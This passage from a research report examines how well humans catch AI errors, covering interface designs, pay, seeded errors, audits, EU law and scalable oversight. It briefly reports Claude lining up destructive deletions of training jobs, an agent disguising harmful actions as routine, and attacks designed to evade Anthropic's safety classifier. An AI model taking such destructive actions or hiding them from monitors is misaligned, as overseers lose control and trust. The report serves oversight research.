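A possible drawback of forcing steps is that people dislike them. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62, compared with 3.78), though the second difference could be due to chance. Across all the designs, the more people liked the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

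These ratings come from people who used the designs for a few minutes. If each AI answer took an extra 30 seconds to appear, someone who handles 100 a day would spend 50 more minutes waiting. Many would probably switch the delay off if they could, just as many Claude Code users have silenced permission prompts. A company could reserve forcing steps for high-stakes answers, which would annoy reviewers less and give them fewer chances to change correct answers to wrong ones. But it would have to identify those high-stakes answers in advance.

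People may also learn to get past a forcing step without thinking. Someone who must answer before seeing the AI's suggestion can pick anything, and someone who must name an assumption can choose the first option on the list. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. The medical questions took about 24 minutes on average, Irons and colleagues' task took 17, the meal task took 15, and even Ghosh and colleagues' sessions lasted only about an hour. Any benefit could fade quickly, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

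Short trials can also make a design look worse than it is. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' participants had to learn a complicated screen while editing a text about unfamiliar research, and they might have used it better after a week. To find out, researchers would need to follow people for months in their normal work and occasionally plant an error.

Laboratory conditions also affect how much people check, even without a new interface design. Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study who saw no uncertainty display opened a link for more than half of the answers, compared with 1% of visits in Pew Research Center's browsing data. The participants had hard medical questions, a search panel and an AI that was wrong half the time. A display that reduces checking from 56% to 32% in that setting may make little difference where almost nobody checks, and a design that makes checking faster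 may not help people who never check.

### How the designs compare

No design in these experiments increased checking while also reducing the number of wrong answers people accepted and improving their final decisions. Short source passages look the most promising for simple facts, because they saved time without an obvious increase in missed errors. There is better evidence that forcing steps reduce overreliance, but they also led people to accept fewer right answers.

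| Design and comparison | Checking | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy | Time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing step, against showing the suggestion at once (Buçinca and colleagues) | Not measured | 64% → 48% | No clear change | Not reported | Moderate: 199 people, but later tests are mixed |
| Questions about an AI's plan, against a "Proceed" button (Ghosh and colleagues) | Not measured | No clear change | Unclear | Not reported | Weak: 214 people, but the analyses conflict |
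| Three passages, against the full article (Irons and colleagues) | Excluded people who rarely looked | About 26% → 19% | No clear change | 28% less | Moderate for speed on simple facts: 162 people across three groups |
| AI explanation, against the full article (Irons and colleagues) | Excluded people who rarely looked | About 26% → 60% | No clear change | 45% less | Moderate evidence of harm when the AI defends the answer |
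| Links from numbers to data, against no links (SymGen) | Not reported | No clear change | No clear change | 20% less | Moderate for speed: 60 people, one kind of text |
| Evidence for each claim, against ordinary source links (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | 8.3 → 12.5 clicks, possibly chance | Not measured | Not measured; similar amount of editing | About 20 minutes suggested for each | Weak: 26 people |
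| Uncertainty bar for the whole answer, against none (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Moderate: 192 people across four groups |
| Uncertainty diagram, against none (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Links 56% → 32%, searches 34% → 25% | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Moderate that checking fell, weak on how much |
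| Shading of uncertain words, against none (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change, though overall agreement rose | No clear change | No clear change | Moderate |
| Confidence and source labels, against none (Warren and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured; small changes in perceived accuracy | Not compared | Strong for first impressions (5,151 people), none for checking |

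## Which incentives make people check

An interface can make a check quicker, but reviewers who gain nothing by finding an error may still skip it. Employers can give them a reason to check by paying for correct decisions or by making them answer for mistakes. Either way, someone has to find out whether the reviewer was right, which is difficult when nobody else looks at the work.

### Paying people for right answers

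Shaw and Nave (2026) tested the effect of pay in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small online replication. Participants tried to solve seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to a chatbot could ask it for help or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants could check its answer by working through the problem themselves.

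The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom could use the chatbot. Those 238 consulted it on just over half of the problems and overrode 20.2% of the wrong answers it gave them. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, counting problems on which they never opened it. They were also more confident than people without it (77%, compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

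In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. The deadline had no clear effect on how much people relied on the chatbot, though Shaw and Nave had expected it to increase reliance. People with a deadline consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of problems and followed 72.3% of its wrong advice, while those without one consulted it on 53.9% and followed 74.6%. The deadline did reduce accuracy on a problem that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, where the share who got it right fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. People without a deadline already followed most of the wrong advice, so they may have been doing little checking that a deadline could prevent.

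In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and were told immediately after each problem whether they had got it right.

| | No pay for accuracy, no feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Problems solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
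| Problems solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Problems solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The override rate more than doubled, and people also followed more of the right advice. The forcing steps in the meal experiment, however, probably made people reject more right advice too. The results may differ because Shaw and Nave's participants earned money only for right answers, so they gained nothing from rejecting advice indiscriminately. Even so, they followed 57.7% of the wrong advice.

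The override rates cover only people who chose to consult the chatbot, and the incentives could have changed who consulted it. But such a change can't explain the whole improvement, because people also solved more problems when the chatbot was wrong, and that figure includes those who didn't consult it.

The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, because the same people received both. Feedback could be responsible for much of the change. Someone who follows the chatbot and immediately learns that the answer was wrong has experienced a failure, and people in the process-control experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey checked more after failures. Most reviewers at work don't get this kind of feedback. For example, a doctor who signs a faulty note may never hear about the fault.

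### Pay without feedback

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of pay without telling participants whether each answer was right. Its five experiments involved 3,132 people and six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

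In the first two experiments, which didn't reward accuracy, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. Among people who could ask the AI, the figures were 6% and 3%. The other three experiments offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows results without and then with these stakes:

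| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Reminder with every question | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Reminders, and AI advice shown automatically | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Some of the smaller increases in "I don't know" answers could be due to chance, but the increases in correct answers were consistent. In the two experiments where people had to request advice, those with money at stake requested it less often (4.9 times out of 6 instead of 5.4, and 4.5 instead of 5.3). People with money at stake must also have rejected more of the advice they saw, because correct answers doubled even when the advice appeared automatically.

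Most people still followed the AI when admitting they didn't know would have cost them less. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined to answer 8% and got the other 76% wrong. On average, that would cost them 36 cents over the six questions. People with the same stakes but no AI would lose about 3 cents, and someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

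Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere, so the experiments can't show whether the stakes led to more checking. If the stakes had made people search the web, those without AI should have got more answers right too. But in the two experiments with reminders, their accuracy didn't improve (28% and 27% in one, 27% in both conditions of the other). The stakes probably made people rely more on what they already knew.

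The reward was tiny, and the AI was wrong almost every time, which is unusual. A larger reward might have a larger effect, as it did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. Pay combined with feedback also looks more effective than pay alone, but the tasks differed. People could solve Shaw and Nave's problems by thinking, but they couldn't work out the colour of a uniform they had forgotten. An experiment that varied pay and feedback separately on the same task would show whether feedback adds to the effect of pay.

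### Answering for mistakes

Some organisations try to make reviewers check by holding them responsible for mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flight task that psychologists have used to study this. Students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on target while watching their gauges and a map. One group also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention and gave instructions for what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

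Checking the aid took little more than a glance at another part of the screen, but the students still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions it gave during the session. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces the errors people make when they use an automated aid. People who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. This suggests that they checked the instruments more, since that was how they could discover the aid's mistakes. It also matters which part of the job people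 must answer for, because a reviewer who has to explain slow work but not missed errors has little reason to look more closely.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that helped them tell friends from enemies. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

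Accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) asked airline pilots to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable didn't significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

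One explanation is that pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter can't make them feel much more accountable. Doctors and lawyers may be similar, which would help explain why professional liability and court fines haven't prevented the errors described earlier. But the link between feeling accountable and checking is only a correlation. Careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, in which case making other pilots feel responsible might not change how much they check.

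### Placing errors on purpose

Pay and accountability work as incentives only if someone discovers the mistakes. Luggage screeners rarely see a real weapon, so many airports use software that adds a picture of one to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. If the screener spots it, a message confirms that it was a test, and if not, a message tells them they missed it. This method, called threat image projection, ensures that airports discover and count these misses, and it gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea back at least to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed artificial signals for radar monitors and factory inspectors.

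Companies that buy data labels from online workers mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work. Workers who get too many of these questions wrong may lose pay or access to tasks.

If reviewers know that a job contains seeded errors but not where they are, every item could be a test. Checking then pays when

s × d × F ≥ c

where s is the share of items with a seeded error, F is the reward for catching it (or the penalty for missing it), and d and c are, as before, the chance that a check finds the error and the cost of the check. Suppose 10% of invoices contain a seeded error, a check finds 60% of them, each one caught earns the reviewer $50, and a check takes six minutes, or $3 of the reviewer's time. The expected reward is 0.10 × 0.60 × $50 = $3, exactly the cost of the check. A reviewer paid any less would do better to skip it. If only 5% of invoices contained a seed, the reward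 would have to be $100.

Nearly all of this incentive may come from the seeded errors. In the earlier invoice example, with a 1% error rate, real errors made a check worth only six cents to the reviewer.

This has a major advantage over paying for correct work. A bonus for each correct invoice encourages checking only if the check is likely to turn a wrong invoice into a right one, which happens less often as the AI improves. With the same six-minute check, the required payments are:

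| AI error rate | Bonus needed for each correct invoice | Reward needed for each seed caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $50 |
| 1% | $500 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $50 |

The company would also have to pay the bonus on almost every invoice. Rewards for finding seeded errors would cost it an average of $3 per invoice, plus the cost of creating the errors and removing any that reviewers miss. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this result for people who label data with AI help. Pay based on accuracy eventually stops motivating them as the AI improves, but pay based on "sentinel" audits, which work much like seeded errors, can sustain some effort at a finite cost however accurate the AI becomes.

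Seeds may also improve d for real errors because they make errors more common. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's visual search experiment, people missed far fewer tools when tools were common. This is one reason airports use seeds.

However, seeding doesn't stop people from getting tired. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, reports on a study of threat image projection data from airport checkpoints. When the workload was high, the share of test images that screeners caught fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. Breaks can help. All of these screeners worked with test images, so the data can't show how much worse they would have done without them. Seeding can still detect a loss of attention within a shift, which an approval rate can't.

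The company can penalize reviewers for each missed seed instead of rewarding them for each catch, but then careful reviewers lose money too. With a $50 penalty and the other numbers unchanged, a reviewer who checks nothing loses an average of $5 per invoice. A reviewer who checks everything still misses 40% of the seeds, and so loses an average of $2 per invoice, plus $3 worth of time. The incentive to check is the same as before, but unless the company raises their basic pay, conscientious reviewers would have good reason to leave.

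### Random audits

A company can ask a second person to re-check a random sample of finished work instead of planting errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do this for their AI systems' code and other research outputs. For each output, they would record whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, what defects the output contained and how serious they were. They would also report how long it took to discover the defects.

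These audits measure real errors, so they don't depend on how realistic the seeded errors are. But they're a weaker incentive when real errors are rare, because most audited items contain no error to miss. If auditors re-check 10% of invoices and 5% of invoices contain an error, only one invoice in 200 is both re-checked and wrong. Even if the auditors found every error in the invoices they re-checked, the penalty for letting one through would have to be $3 ÷ (0.005 × 0.60) = $1,000 to make a $3 check worthwhile.

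An audit gives a much stronger incentive if it can establish whether the reviewer did the check, whatever the result. If reviewers lost $50 for each audited invoice they hadn't checked, each skipped check would cost them an average of $5, more than the $3 it saves them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study a similar incentive, a reward for observable checking. When the reward covers a fifth of the cost of their effort, more workers in the model verify the AI's output, and using AI lowers the quality of their work in fewer cases. The benefits vary with workers' ability, and nobody has yet tested the model on workers.

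Rewarding checking is difficult because it requires a sign of checking that people can't easily fake. If a company rewards reviewers for opening sources, they will open more of them, but some will close them unread. Tracking mouse movement, as Salomons's AI-training platform did, is even worse because it penalises people who sit still to read.

Reviewers' work can be tested with both planted errors and audits. Planted errors give reviewers a steady incentive to check and provide a quick estimate of the catch rate, and audits show whether real errors resemble the planted ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws in the work of their own AI agents and report the share that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It notes that no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

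### When reviewers learn to beat the test

Reviewers may learn to recognise seeds without checking the rest of the work. Suppose half of the seeded errors in the invoice example have suspiciously round totals. A reviewer can catch those at a glance and needs a proper check only for the other half, so the expected value of a proper check falls from $3 to $1.50. The reviewer could have an excellent catch rate on seeds while missing real errors, which don't have round totals. Reusing test questions causes a similar problem, because online workers can tell each other about them.

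*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of test images that are representative of the items screeners need to find. It also recommends accounting for how hard each image is, including the angle of the object and how much else is in the bag. For AI outputs, the system's own past mistakes are an obvious source of planted errors, and would look more natural than invented ones. But these are only the mistakes people have already found, so a company that plants no others will learn nothing about the kinds its reviewers always miss.

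Hofer and Schwaninger also strongly recommend pooling test results over time before judging anyone. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 60% who sees 20 seeds will often score between about 40% and 80% by luck alone. With 200 seeds, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. If someone reviews 100 items a day and 2% are seeded, collecting 200 results takes 100 working days. If a company bases pay or dismissals on only a few seeds, those decisions will partly reflect luck.

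### False alarms and rejecting too much

A reward for catching seeds can make it profitable to reject everything. In the invoice example, someone who rejects every invoice without reading it catches all the seeds and earns an average of $5 per invoice. A careful reviewer earns $3 and spends $3 worth of time. The company therefore also needs a penalty for false alarms (correct invoices that a reviewer rejects). With 10% of invoices seeded and the rest correct, the penalty would have to be at least $5.56 per false alarm to make rejecting everything unprofitable (0.90 × $5.56 ≈ $5).

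To apply the penalty, the company has to know which rejected items were correct. It can investigate rejections, as airports do by searching the bags that screeners stop, or include items that experts have already confirmed as correct. The penalty also slightly reduces what careful reviewers earn, because they too reject some correct items. If they wrongly rejected 5% of the correct invoices, they would lose about 25 cents per invoice.

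Large penalties for missed errors can also make honest reviewers too defensive. Suppose a missed error costs the reviewer $50 and a false alarm costs $1. To lose as little as possible, the reviewer should reject any item with more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. That threshold may be right for a command that could wipe a disk, but for most work it would cause needless delays. It could also introduce errors if reviewers replace the rejected answers with their own, as happened with Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

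Paying reviewers only for the errors they find encourages them to report errors that aren't there. Shaw and Nave avoided this problem by paying for the correct final answer, whether it came from following the chatbot or overriding it. An employer can do the same with seeded items, whose correct answers are already known, as long as some of the outputs under review are right and some are wrong.

### Speed targets

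Many employers also reward speed, which works against any incentive to check. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that productivity targets and lack of time push people from careful scrutiny towards routine acceptance. It suggests that relying on automation is then a reasonable response to the job, especially when people expect to lose more than they gain by questioning the system. The article is a commentary, not an experiment.

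A speed target raises c, the reviewer's cost of checking. If spending six minutes on a check also reduces the reviewer's productivity bonus by an average of $2, the check costs $5 instead of $3. The company then has to raise the reward for catching a seed from $50 to about $83 to offset its own bonus, so leaving review time out of the target would be cheaper.

Larger rewards can't offset a strict time limit. If reviewers have three minutes per item, as some of Bard's raters did, no reward will make a six-minute check possible. A larger reward may still make them check more carefully during those three minutes, but it could also make them reject more items on a guess.

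## What the evidence means for oversight that relies on human reviewers

Better interfaces and incentives may raise catch rates, but many safety plans and laws assume that reviewers will catch errors. The harm from a missed check depends on what the plan relies on reviewers to do.

### What three schemes need from reviewers

RLHF depends on raters usually picking the better answer. Some carelessness is tolerable because the reward model learns from many comparisons, and random mistakes partly cancel out. When Wu reversed 10% of labels at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Mistakes that raters share do more damage. If most raters prefer a fluent wrong answer because nobody looked it up, the model learns to write answers like it.

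When a person approves an agent's actions, mistakes don't average out, because a single missed command can delete a database. The reviewer has to read each request, understand what it would do and refuse it if it is dangerous. Reviewers need to catch a high proportion of the dangerous requests, but these are rare, and people are especially likely to miss rare events.

Laws on human oversight mostly require companies to make checking possible. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable these people to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

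Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since doctors in the Pakistan trial were still susceptible to wrong advice even after 20 hours of training on AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that gives its doctors too little time to read AI-written notes can undo any safeguards the software company built in. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it doesn't require anyone to measure that share.

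The EU postponed Article 14 in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

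Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, a company may fully automate such a decision if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary or the law authorises it. Even then, the company needs safeguards, which may include letting the person ask for human intervention.

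A company can also stay outside Article 22 by having someone review each decision, so it has a reason to add a reviewer, even one who does very little. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that this works only if the reviewer has the power to change the result and uses it. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the EU's data protection board has consistently called for meaningful human involvement. A signature doesn't show whether the reviewer read the file, so a company would need better evidence to prove that the review was real, such as records of which files the reviewer opened or the share of deliberately planted errors the reviewer caught.

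The EU may still change the GDPR. Its member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026) and now have to negotiate with the other EU institutions. An earlier draft of that position dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the campaign group EDRi.

### Adding more reviewers

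Suppose an agent asks a person to approve 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's paid testers did, 8.6 get through on average. The company could ask more people to review every action and block it if any of them refuses. If n people review independently and each has a catch rate of r, the number of dangerous actions that get through is

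10 × (1 − r)ⁿ

The benefit of adding people depends heavily on how good each one is:

| Number of independent reviewers | Get through if each catches 13.6% | Get through if each catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.8 | less than 0.01 |
| 16 | 1.0 | practically 0 |

At the testers' catch rate, 16 people would be needed to stop 90% of the dangerous actions. If each spent 30 seconds on every action, they would need 133 hours in total. If each also independently refused 3% of the harmless actions, and one refusal was enough to block an action, the group would block about 39% of the harmless actions.

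Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it considers it disproportionate. A second reviewer makes a large difference if both people check carefully, but adds little if both barely look.

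The formula also assumes that reviewers miss different things. Suppose two of the ten dangerous actions look so ordinary that nobody refuses them, and each reviewer catches 17% of the other eight, which keeps their overall catch rate at 13.6%. Two reviewers would still let through about 7.5, as the formula predicts, so a company that tested the idea with two people wouldn't notice the problem. But 16 reviewers would let through 2.4 instead of 1.0, and no number of reviewers could stop more than eight. Reviewers might also check less carefully if they knew that 15 other people were looking.

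### Three ways to spend 500 minutes

A single reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of the 1,000 actions needs 500 minutes. The reviewer could instead spend ten minutes on each of 50 actions and leave the other 950 unread. Suppose that careful review catches 80% of the dangerous actions, and that a list of the 50 riskiest-looking actions contains seven of the ten dangerous ones. Both numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on where the reviewer looks:

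| How the reviewer spends the time | Dangerous actions reviewed | Catch rate on those | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on all 1,000 | 10 | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| 10 minutes on 50 chosen at random | 0.5 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 10 minutes on the 50 riskiest | 7 | 80% | 5.6 |

Carefully reviewing the actions listed as riskiest stops 5.6 of the ten dangerous ones, four times as many as glancing at every action. Even if the list contained only two of the ten, careful review would stop 1.6 of them, slightly more than the quick glances. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action would have to catch 56% of the dangerous ones to match the 5.6.

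The list could come from an AI model, like the one that directed reviewers to suspect items in Brunello and colleagues' simulation. The risk is that nobody looks at the three dangerous actions the model left off. Shi and colleagues warn that choosing items for review by the model's confidence can keep people from seeing its confident mistakes. In their data, Anthropic's Sonnet model stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. For Google's Gemini, it was 68%, and guessing would give 50%. An agent trying to hide a harmful action would also try to make it look routine.

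Random audits stop few dangerous actions because most of the actions they check are harmless. In this example, there is about a 60% chance that a random sample of 50 actions contains no dangerous ones. But random audits are good for measuring how common dangerous actions are. Suppose the company audits 40 batches this way, so the reviewer examines 2,000 of 40,000 actions. On average, 20 of the 2,000 are dangerous and the reviewer finds 16, though the number found could easily be anywhere from 8 to 24 by chance. After allowing for the 20% that the reviewer misses, the company would estimate that between 0.5% and 1.5% of all actions are dangerous, which is close enough to the true figure of 1% to be useful. The same audits would have stopped only 16 of the 400 dangerous actions, or 4%.

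A company can't get this estimate by reviewing only the riskiest actions, because it would learn nothing about the others. In the example, 14% of the actions on the list are dangerous, which is 14 times the true rate. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the review time on the riskiest actions and the rest on a random sample of the others. If the reviewer checked the 45 riskiest and five random others, they would still stop about five of the ten dangerous actions, assuming the dangerous ones on the list were spread evenly through it. The company would slowly learn from the random sample how many dangerous actions the list was missing.

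### When AI helps people check AI

Research on scalable oversight tries to make each reviewer better instead. The largest recent test is the October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, who collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight datasets, and some required people to spot lies by a model, unsafe plans for an agent or attempts at sabotage. At least three people answered each question without help, and at least three answered it with each of two kinds of AI help. Their most common answer counted as the group's.

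Without help, the groups were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5%, so anyone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. Researchers call this potential gain from combining people and AI "complementarity".

One kind of help showed people candidate answers from Sonnet. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in some of them.

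| Kind of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Divided task (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Seeing the models' candidate answers barely changed the groups' overall accuracy, but the groups corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet would get about 347 wrong. People without help would get about 127 of those right, while people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers would get only about 71 right. Even someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the people would be right about 72% of the time if the people had seen Sonnet's answers, compared with 78% if they hadn't.

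The details suggest why the help had so little benefit. Sonnet's list sometimes ranked a wrong answer first and the right one lower. On the dataset about lying, only 11% of raters who chose an answer from such a list picked the right one, even though they didn't know the ranking. In the divided tasks, people had little left to contribute. On the culture questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

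Shi and colleagues also tried collecting the person's and the model's answers first, then having software choose between them. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures, and human and model answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the person's answers or always using the model's, whichever were more accurate.

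These comparisons are observational, as Shi and colleagues point out. They recruited people separately for each condition and have no record of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. One kind of help always used Sonnet and the other always used Gemini, so the study can't show which kind is better. The models couldn't search the web when they were helping people, although they could when the team tested them alone on two of the datasets. The lack of web search may partly explain why Sonnet's candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points on one of those two datasets. On questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

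The team also left out tasks on which models were already close to perfect. For example, one model scored 95.8% on a dataset about finding hidden backdoors in code. The study therefore covers tasks that are still hard for AI, where people have the most to add.

If the help did cause the drop, overall accuracy could mislead developers working on scalable oversight. A developer might see it rise by two points and conclude that AI help makes raters better supervisors. But the raters would be approving more of the model's mistakes, and training on their judgments would reinforce those mistakes. Developers therefore need to measure the effect of AI help on the questions the AI gets wrong. They also need to keep some judgments from people who haven't seen the AI's answer, as the results from Schroeder and colleagues' annotators showed.

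Showing reviewers source material may help more than showing them the AI's verdict or explanations. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict. Similarly, Irons and colleagues found that people missed fewer errors with source passages than with AI explanations. Dividing a task into parts carries a further risk. In another study that Shi and colleagues cite, this approach failed completely at detecting deception because the parts covered the conversation's topic but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

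The results don't support replacing people with a second AI model either, because Sonnet and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes. On the questions Shi and colleagues held back for testing, choosing perfectly between the two models' answers would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78% to 79% for choosing perfectly between a person's answer and either model's. People know things that the models don't, but nobody has found a reliable way to tell when to believe the person. The study can't show whether any of this would hold for AI systems much more capable than people.

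### Strengthening human review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want to keep human oversight and make it work. They argue that nobody can test an agent on every sequence of actions before release, and that people who look only at its finished work will miss errors, so people have to supervise the agent while it works. But the more people use agents, the more they lose the attention and skills that supervision requires. If companies use these people's careless approvals to train the next model, they may pass the problem on to it.

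Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important moments and displays that help people catch up when they lose track of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their own skills. Some evidence supports this approach. Professional transcriptionists removed most of the serious errors from dictated medical notes when checking was their whole job. In the example of 1,000 actions, raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 50% would stop 3.6 more of the ten dangerous ones.

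The biggest problem is the volume of work to review. Naito calculates that if it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 years before they fall behind. A second doubling adds another 2.6 years but requires twice as many new reviewers as the first. This applies where anyone can submit work, as in courts and patent offices. Naito accepts that a hospital, where the number of patients limits the work, may be able to keep up. Even there, reviewers need methods that work, and no interface design tested so far has both increased checking and improved people's final decisions.

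### Making institutions prove that review works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what those policies expect of them. He also argued that promising human oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and let the agency and its supplier avoid blame. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after public review of its case and democratic approval.

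Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted staff to approve the 1,000 actions would first have to measure the staff's catch rate. A result of 13.6% would probably end the plan, or at least stop the agency from presenting approval as its main safeguard. A test with 200 seeded errors could be enough. If staff caught 90% of them, the agency could be fairly confident that their true catch rate for similar errors was between 86% and 94%.

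However, a test result can go out of date quickly. An agency that tests its reviewers in January may be using a different model by June, with rarer mistakes that are harder to spot. Repeating the approval process for each new model would take too long, but skipping it would leave the agency relying on old evidence. The agency also has an interest in choosing an easy test. If it must prove that the new system is safe but never tests the staff who currently make the decisions alone, it may reject an AI that would make fewer mistakes than they do. Green's proposal is also about governments, and private companies have no comparable public vote.

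### Automating the routine checks

Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to handle routine approvals and involves people less often. The classifier blocks risky actions, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

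In one incident inside the company, Claude tried to shut down processes on a large computing cluster during a long session and had lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person many hours into the same session might well have approved them. In the example of 1,000 actions, a classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands lets through 1.1 of them instead of 8.6.

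That figure comes from clearly dangerous commands. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Developers who rely on a classifier also have reason to worry that it will miss the same problems as the agent, since Sonnet and Gemini often made the same mistakes.

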